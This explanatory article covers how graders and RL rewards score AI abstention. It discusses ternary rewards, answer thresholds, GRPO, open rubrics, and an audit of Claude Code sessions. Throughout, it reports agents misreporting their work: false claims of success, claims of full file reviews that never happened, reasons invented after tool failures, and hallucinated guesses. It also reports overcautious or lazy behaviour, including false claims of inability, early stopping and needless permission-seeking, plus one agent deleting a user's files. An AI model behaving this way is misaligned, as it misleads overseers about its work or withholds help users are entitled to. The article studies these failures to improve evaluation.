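# Rewarding AI systems for admitting they cannot do a task, without rewarding them for giving up

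## What can a grader do when a model says "I cannot do this"?

Developers train AI language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a check of a database, a second language model or a person. Many graders give points only for a finished, correct result. A model then gains nothing by admitting that it could not do the work, and it may gain by claiming success if the grader accepts the claim without checking it. But if the grader rewards the admission, the model can collect those points on work that it could have done.

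Abstention means declining to give an answer or result, whether the model writes "I don't know" to a factual question or "I cannot do this" halfway through a programming job. The theory of how to score it goes back at least to 1970, to pattern-recognition systems that either classified an input or rejected it. Abstention is harder to score for language-model agents, which act through tools such as file editors, web browsers and booking systems, because an agent produces both a piece of work and a report on it, and the two can disagree.

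### Six endings of one task

Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to cancel two tickets and refund the $686 she paid. The agent can look up bookings, read the fare rules and write to the booking database, and the rules allow the refund. The conversation can end in at least six ways. The last column gives the score from a grader that checks only whether the final state of the database is correct.

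| Ending | Booking database | Message to the customer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | Two cancellations, $686 refund | Reports the cancellations and the $686 | 1 |
| Honest mistake | Two cancellations, $586 refund after a misread fee rule | Reports the cancellations and the $586 | 0 |
| False success | No change | Reports the cancellations and the $686 | 0 |
| Honest admission | No change, because the payment tool is down | Reports that the refund failed, and why | 0 |
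| False inability | No change, although every tool works | States that the system does not allow the refund | 0 |
| Partial work, reported as such | One cancellation, $343 refund | Reports one ticket as done and the other as open | 0 |

An honest mistake and a false success both leave the customer with a wrong result that looks right, but a grader can tell them apart by checking the agent's own records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a report as an overclaim when it contradicts evidence already in the agent's context, so they don't have to guess at intent. A study that has only the outcome and the closing message can't separate out honest mistakes, so in such a study "false success" has the wider sense of any wrong or unfinished result presented as correct or complete.

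The list covers only what a model can do, so it leaves out refusals on grounds of harm, such as declining to write malware. A grader has to distinguish these refusals from admissions of inability, though the wording often overlaps ("I can't help with that"). For example, when Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused outright to do the three reviews framed around risk or security. The researchers left those refusals out of the count of admissions and judged the model on the two remaining tasks.

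### What a check of the result misses

The database check in the table is close to real practice. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed conversations from the successor test, tau2-bench, by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616, the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not happened. In 753, it acknowledged that it could not finish, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The remaining 361 matched both patterns or neither, and all 1,730 conversations scored zero.

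Advani's sorting by text patterns agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200, so it is fairly reliable as a description of wording. It is a weaker measure of honesty because it counts a message such as "I'm unable to apply that override" as an honest failure whether or not the agent could have applied it. Some of the 753 may therefore be false claims of inability.

A grader can also pass an agent that did nothing. If the customer's tickets are non-refundable, the agent should look up the booking, explain the rule and change nothing. An agent that never opens the booking leaves the database in the same state. An audit of agent tests, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language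 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, does not distinguish an incorrect patch from a response that expresses uncertainty.

Advani tested whether a second language model could detect false successes by reading the whole conversation, using five such judges with five prompts and, in one further condition, supplying the full task specification. None got above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. Confident closing language, which is common in false successes, misled the judges.

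Both cases lack a comparison of the report with the record of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, made that comparison by hand for 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They also point out that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and finished work inaccurately. A single number from the database therefore cannot measure both the quality of the work and the truth of the report.

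Smyth and colleagues automated part of the comparison. Their software used the tool calls to list the files from which the agent had received any content, and a judge model compared the agent's report with that list. The agent touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. Of the other 774 runs, the agent disclosed the gap in 152, did not mention it in 213 and explicitly claimed a full review in 409. The measure was lenient, since a single line unique to a file counted as touching it. Silence about a gap is worth adding to the six endings, because it gives the reader a wrong idea of what was done even though the agent states nothing false.

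A model that declines a task can still say something false. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents whose tools failed without returning the requested value. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents either asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. An agent may invent a reason even when it really cannot do the task, so a grader that rewards every message of the form "I cannot, because ..." will sometimes reward an invented reason.

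### The three-way reward and the answer threshold

The simplest fix is to score abstention separately from correct and wrong answers. In the usual form of this three-way reward, which papers call ternary, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is the error penalty.

Let p be the success chance, the probability that an honest attempt at the task succeeds. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

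p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when (1 + λ)p exceeds λ, that is, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gave the optimum rule for a recognition system that may reject an input. Chow worked with costs instead of points. In his model, as described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, misclassification has one cost and rejection another, and the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected cost of classifying is higher than the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the system rejects when 1 − p > d. Setting d = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold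 above.

Take the airline task again, and suppose that the booking tool is unreliable, so that an honest attempt succeeds six times in ten.

| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score of answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The agent's ability is the same in every row, so the right decision changes only because the penalty for an error changes. The row for λ = 0 is ordinary accuracy scoring, where a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than an admission.

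A designer can get the same decisions without negative scores by awarding a credit, a, for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. Adding λ to each score and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. Because 1 + λ is positive, neither step changes which option has the higher expected score, so a penalty of λ is equivalent to a credit of λ/(1 + λ) with no penalty. For λ = 3 the credit is 0.75. At p = 0.6, answering is then worth 0.6 and abstaining 0.75, a gap of −0.15, which is the table's −0.6 divided by four. Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit form because people grasp it faster. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A designer who uses both a credit and a penalty gets a threshold of (a + λ)/(1 + λ), higher than either would give alone.

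Among the six endings, the three-way reward separates the honest admission (0) from the false success (−λ). An agent that notices the failed refund before it writes its message now scores λ points higher by reporting the failure than by claiming success. But an honest mistake still gets the same −λ as a false success, and a false inability gets the same 0 as an honest admission. Partly finished work has no score of its own, so the grader must treat it as wrong or as an abstention.

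Treating false claims of inability the same as honest admissions matters most. With λ = 3, an agent that would succeed 95% of the time loses an expected 0.8 points by declining, so the reward does favour trying. But this incentive depends on the agent having a usable estimate of its chance of success, p, and it weakens once effort is penalised.

### From a score to a change in the model

The threshold describes an ideal chooser who knows p and picks the better option. Reinforcement learning changes a model in a cruder way, and explaining it requires three terms. The policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities over possible outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The reward is the number the grader gives the rollout.

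Many of the training experiments on abstention use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The software samples a group of rollouts for the same task, 64 in the original work and often 8 or 16 since. For each rollout it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The effect of a score in GRPO therefore depends on the group's average. An abstention that scores 0 becomes more probable when that average is below 0 and less probable when it is above 0.

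If eight rollouts of the airline task produce two verified successes, three false successes and three honest admissions, their advantages depend on the reward as follows.

| Rollout | Correct 1, all else 0 | Three-way, λ = 1 | Three-way, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success (2) | +1.73 | +1.44 | +1.11 |
| Honest admission (3) | −0.58 | +0.16 | +0.52 |
| False success (3) | −0.58 | −1.12 | −1.26 |

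Under the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages the admission exactly as strongly as the false claim. The three-way reward gives the admission a higher advantage than the false claim, and a larger penalty for false claims raises the advantage of admissions and lowers that of successes. Giving admissions a credit of 0.75 with no penalty for false claims produces the same numbers as the last column, because subtracting the mean removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, the credit version would give advantages a quarter the size.

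When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group and p is the probability that each one succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. A group of eight abstentions also has identical rewards. If the model has stopped attempting a task, its rollouts on that task contain no success for the method to reinforce.

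The original GRPO objective also has a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term, which keeps the current policy close to a reference model, usually a copy from before training. The divergence is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of (current probability / reference probability), and it is zero when the two models agree. GRPO multiplies the divergence by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts it as a separate term in the training objective, leaving the rewards and advantages unchanged.

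Suppose a model abstained on 5% of attempts at some task before training and now abstains on half. Counting only the choice between answering and abstaining, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. If a coefficient of 0.04 applies to the response as a whole, the penalty for this large change is about 0.03, which is small compared with advantages of around 1 like those in the table above. Some training recipes omit the penalty altogether, including *AgentMath* (2025), which does so to make exploration easier, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

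### False success and false inability

A reward that trains a model to decline every task will eliminate false success, and one that trains it never to decline will eliminate false inability. Neither model is much use, but each would get a perfect mark on a test that measures only the failure it avoids.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring false reports of success and useful help separately. Each of its 100 tasks gives the model a tool call that has already failed, for instance because of a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and human annotators judge the reply. With ordinary instructions, six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of replies. When told to report status, evidence, limitation and next action in four separate fields, they did so in 0.8%. A model that refused every task would also avoid false reports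 of success, so the annotators recorded whether each reply gave useful help, such as asking for the attachment again. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% with ordinary instructions to 98.8% with the four fields.

In all 100 tasks, however, the tool had failed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that without matching tasks in which the tool works, they cannot tell from their results whether the stricter instructions would also make models report a blockage that does not exist. A fair trial of any reward for admissions needs both kinds of task. To succeed, the reward must make the same model less likely to claim success when it has failed and less likely to claim inability when it could have done the work.

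## Why do graders that give nothing for "I don't know" get false answers?

A grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else sets both the error penalty and the answer threshold at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that such grading is a main reason why language models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Developers compare models mostly on tests that give nothing for an abstention. They keep the data, algorithms and training methods that raise the scores, and so end up with models that guess.

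The paper also covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model will make some false statements even if its training text contains no errors, mainly about facts that appear only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday.

### A guess never scores less than an abstention

A right-or-wrong grader gives 0 for an abstention and either 0 or 1 for an answer. An answer therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average. This is true however well the model judges its own knowledge. A search tool doesn't change this, because when the search finds nothing useful, a wrong guess still scores no lower than an abstention.

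Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the three-way reward calculated from the models' percentages.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, λ = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
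| Points per 100 questions, λ = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than the other model, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.08 per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly one in eleven of the guesses it had withheld was correct, so abstaining was the better choice at any threshold much above 10%.

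### What popular benchmarks give for an abstention

Kalai and colleagues picked ten tests from four well-known leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, where a software patch must pass its tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

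The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user conversations on a ten-point scale. Even there, Kalai and colleagues expect "I don't know" to score below a partly false answer, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors.

Ten tests are a small sample, and some developers already report other measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reports a net score that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Humanity's Last Exam reports accuracy and calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. But a low calibration error doesn't mean few false answers, because a model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

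Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests would solve the problem. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test can correct that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But abstaining more lowers the score on nearly every accuracy test, so a developer who fixes hallucination does worse on the main leaderboards. OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also concludes that the widely used accuracy tests themselves must stop rewarding lucky guesses.

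### Stating the score in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is the open rubric, a question that states how the grader will score right answers, errors and abstentions. The statement can give the penalty or the equivalent abstention credit. Some exams for people have long done this, among them India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint lists the middle one as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

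If the instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to estimate it, and a model tuned for one penalty will abstain too much or too little under another. If they do state it, one model can in principle do best under every penalty. When it is unsure, it can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four frontier models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, asking whether each scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. In this consistency check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below gives the mean score without the check, then with it.

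| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would reject it. The two unstated columns also give the shares of correct and wrong answers, since the score at λ = 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fall from about 44% of questions to 14% and its correct answers from 49% to 42%, so about a fifth of the answers the check withheld were right. For Gemini 3 Pro, about a third were right.

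The penalty alone accounts for much of the improvement. At λ = 1, the check raises every score even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. Without the check, stating the penalty helps the models, most clearly Grok 4, whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains at a stated penalty of 0 are small and come from a different procedure. The instructions there forbid abstention, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree.

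Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A score is negative exactly when the share of the model's answers that are right is below the answer threshold. So when the models were supposed to answer only above 75% confidence, fewer than 75% of their answers were right, and at the 90% threshold fewer than 90% were. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. The check improved the scores at these penalties too.

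### Do models follow a stated rule?

When a model abstains more under a stated rule, it may be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it may be abstaining simply because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these explanations in a study of small open models. The main set was 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used the rule from the *Nature* paper and varied the threshold. In half of the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

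| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The reply line greatly raised abstention, while the threshold hardly affected it. Without the line, a stricter threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. On average, a checkpoint's choices were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right on 13.5% of questions. For example, it might decline at one threshold and answer at a higher one. For one checkpoint, the share was 40.1%. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the 75% threshold, abstention was 24% when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases.

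A model that abstains on more than 90% of questions might still be following the rule, if its estimated chance of being right is below 50% on nearly all of them. Moon tested whether such estimates would be reasonable. Each model answered every question and then judged whether its answer was correct, and Moon used labelled questions to convert these judgements into probabilities. Software that applied the 50% threshold to these probabilities released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the reply line, the same models answered only 7%, so by this measure they abstained much more often than the rule called for.

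Moon also showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model follows it exactly, the average was 0.037. The models could fail to apply the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate the probability, although some also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer.

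Software outside the model can apply the threshold consistently, but it needs good probabilities. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one question set, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, the answers released at the 75% threshold scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

These results come from small models answering short factual questions, and the 12 checkpoints come from closely related training recipes. Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, responded almost as little to the threshold when the prompt included the reply line. The four frontier models in the *Nature* study did respond to it, so size or training probably matters. But even a large model can respond poorly. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

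In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results by combining a scoring rule with other instructions in the prompt. The rule announced in the prompt is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The researchers also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, so they could count the errors it had avoided and the right answers it had withheld.

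On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with this prompt answered 56.4% of the questions. It withheld 63.6% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 80.8% of those that would have been right. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked much less well. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and gave fewer than half of the answers that would have been right, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

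Zong and colleagues score abstention by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers given, then subtracting 1. They report an average improvement of 28.7% on this score over releasing the same number of answers, chosen by the model's stated confidence. The score was about 78% higher for Llama 3 8B and 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but about 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

Under the announced payoffs, answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 70%. None of the three models averaged that accuracy on the questions they answered. At the reported rates, GPT-5 mini would earn about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, while a model that always abstained would earn 0.40. The prompt helped the models choose which answers to withhold, but they still answered too often under these payoffs.

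GPT-5 mini's responses to extreme scoring rules confirm that it wasn't working out expected scores. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when almost certain, but the share of wrong answers it withheld stayed at about 48%. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share withheld to 78%. But the model should then have abstained every time, because abstaining scored more than even a correct answer, and it still gave two thirds of the answers it had right.

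### Benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers

Some public benchmarks already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It deducts points for wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

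Models can rank very differently on accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded on the test until then, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. Out of every hundred questions, it answered 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and abstained on 6. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% but scored well below the leading models on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

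Rates may have fallen further since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news report, gives that rate for a then-unreleased Google model on an updated version of the test in November 2026. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Without that accuracy condition, a model that always abstained would have the lowest possible rate, zero.

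Even together, the two figures don't measure over-abstention. A model with 45% accuracy and a rate of 4.2%, as defined above, gives about 2 wrong answers per hundred questions and abstains on 53. The figures don't show how many of those 53 it could have answered correctly. Asking the model for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would give that number.

### Do people want a model that abstains?

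A developer may object that customers prefer a model that always answers, and that a leaderboard full of abstentions would reward unhelpful products. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, makes the related point in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model isn't very useful if it says "I don't know" to everything.

Open rubrics address the leaderboard part of the objection. A model that can follow the stated rule loses no accuracy, because the instructions for the accuracy version of the test are to guess. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell behind o4-mini under ordinary scoring but moved ahead once the question included a request for a best guess. The small models that Moon tested would benefit less, because the threshold barely affects their behavior.

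The part about users is harder to answer because Kalai and colleagues didn't measure which behaviour people prefer. They also concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold with a real question, so somebody has to choose a default for ordinary conversation. OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any positive penalty for errors, whether the penalty makes guessing worthwhile at 5% confidence or only at 95%.

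### From a changed test to a changed reward

A training reward changes a model's behaviour directly, while an evaluation affects it through developers, who use the results to choose between models and methods. Kalai and colleagues propose a change to evaluations, but they did not train a model to test it. Their case study applied a consistency check to models that were already trained, so the results show which system scores higher but not what a model would learn if that score became its reward.

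Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences.

Moon used worked examples instead of a reward to train OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer only when its calibrated probability of being right exceeded a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, where it should have answered more. When trained on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But both versions were fragile. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." raised the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold to over 90%. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better and earned a positive score at the 75%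 threshold, which it had not been trained on.

Earlier work that Moon reviews found similar trouble with reinforcement learning when the rule was in the prompt. One group found that decisions stayed insensitive to the threshold. Another group, which developed a method called Reinforced Hesitation, found that a single model responded only weakly to the penalty it was told, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

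Training for other goals can also change how confidently a model answers. In all four model families that Moon studied, training on preferred responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. Search-agent training has also reduced "I don't know" answers. The evidence is mixed for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) states in its full title that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of three-turn conversations in which reasoning generally reduced false claims, though DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Longer reasoning also produced longer answers, with more claims that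 could be wrong. That test measured errors in what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training makes them abstain less.

Using a test's penalty in training also creates a new risk. On a test with λ = 3, a model with a negative score ranks below one that always abstains. If the same score is the training reward, training makes the model abstain more often, and its quickest way to improve may be to stop answering.

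## What do users mean when they call an agent lazy or over-cautious?

A model that has stopped answering is easy to spot on a benchmark that counts abstentions. In a product, the developer usually learns of it when users complain that the agent is lazy. ChatGPT users have occasionally made this complaint since 2023, according to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). Chat users can spot and correct an error at once, but an agent may run for hours before anyone looks at the result, so skipped work is harder to notice.

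"Lazy" and "over-cautious" cover at least five behaviours, and only some of them involve a false statement.

| Complaint | Example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | "This is a good stopping point", with work left to do | Neither, if the agent says what is left; false inability if it invents a limit |
| Skipping the hard part | Patching a symptom and leaving the cause | False success if the agent reports a full fix; otherwise neither |
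| Asking for needless permission | "Should I continue?" | Neither |
| Blaming something outside the task | "That test was already failing" | An honest report if true; close to false inability if untrue |
| Claiming completion | "I removed all of them", when some remain | False success |

One programmer's diary, *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, has examples of several of these behaviors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would identify the root cause of a bug, say that fixing it was a lot of work and choose the simplest fix instead. The work was poor, but the agent described it honestly. When told to remove every regular expression (a text-matching pattern) from the code, it left some in and reported that all were gone, which is a false success. In what looks like false inability, OpenAI's agent, Codex, avoided inspecting files by saying it was running out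 of time, even with plenty of room left in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account).

An agent that asks permission makes no claim about the work, but the work stops until the user answers. Sometimes the question is worth the delay. Nolan describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that deleted almost all the files on an investor's Mac. Developers who discourage questions get complaints that their agents ask too little. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco objects to a paragraph that Claude Code produced as part of its own instructions. The paragraph tells the agent that the user isn't watching and that it should take reversible steps without asking.

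Whether a stop is premature depends on what the agent knew when it stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that meet a fault in their environment halfway through a repair, counts a handoff as premature if the agent stops before it has enough evidence about the fault or gives up when a valid repair is still possible. The opposite error is over-persistence, where the agent has enough evidence of a lasting barrier but keeps making useless calls, uses up its budget or tries something unsafe. A user who sees only the closing message often can't tell which of these happened.

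### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

The most detailed complaint came in April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed issue #42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had analyzed months of logs to explain a decline that began in February. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports her saying that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences.

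The logs seem to come from one engineer. benvanik (2026) published the analysis and a counting script in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and says Claude did the analysis using his own data. It covers 6,852 session files from four projects between January 30 and April 1, 2026, with 234,760 tool calls and more than 18,000 user prompts.

The script, which counted early stopping and permission-seeking, is a stop hook, a small program that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for 49 phrases, such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "pre-existing". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and sends the agent a correction, such as "Sessions are unlimited. Continue working." It does this at most once per turn.

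The audit gives a total of 173 blocked stops from March 8 to 25, and none before. It breaks them down as follows.

| Category | Typical phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming something else | "not caused by my changes" | 73 |
| Seeking permission | "want me to keep going?" | 40 |
| Stopping early | "natural checkpoint" | 18 |
| Calling a defect a known limitation | "future work" | 14 |
| Blaming the length of the session | "getting long" | 4 |

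These categories add up to 149, and the audit's daily counts add up to 176, so the total is approximate. The script also counts each message only under the first phrase it matches, and it checks for blame first. A message that blamed an old bug and then asked whether to continue would count only as blame.

The audit also measured how the agent worked. The figures below include how often it read files before changing them and how often it reversed itself mid-answer ("oh wait", "actually").

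| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | Mar 24–Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Self-reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The audit attributes this to the model writing less private reasoning before acting. Much of that reasoning was hidden from March onwards, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both the reasoning and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and about 600 in March.

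### How far the audit's numbers can be trusted

The press repeated the rise from zero to 173, but it is the weakest figure. benvanik wrote the hook in response to the behaviour, adding each phrase after an incident. If the hook wasn't running before March 8, the zero means only that matches weren't being counted. The engineer also ran more sessions at once, one to three in February and five to ten or more in early March, so the number of matches would have risen even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

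The rates in the second table are better evidence because they adjust for the amount of work, but they include little data from the good period. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits before February 13 and about 15,000 between March 8 and 23, and benvanik says that Claude had deleted most of his January logs. The evidence for the audit's claim about wasted computing is even weaker. The audit reports 119,341 requests to the model in March but only 1,498 in February, when there were 5,608 user prompts. Since a prompt normally needs at least one request, the February logs are probably incomplete.

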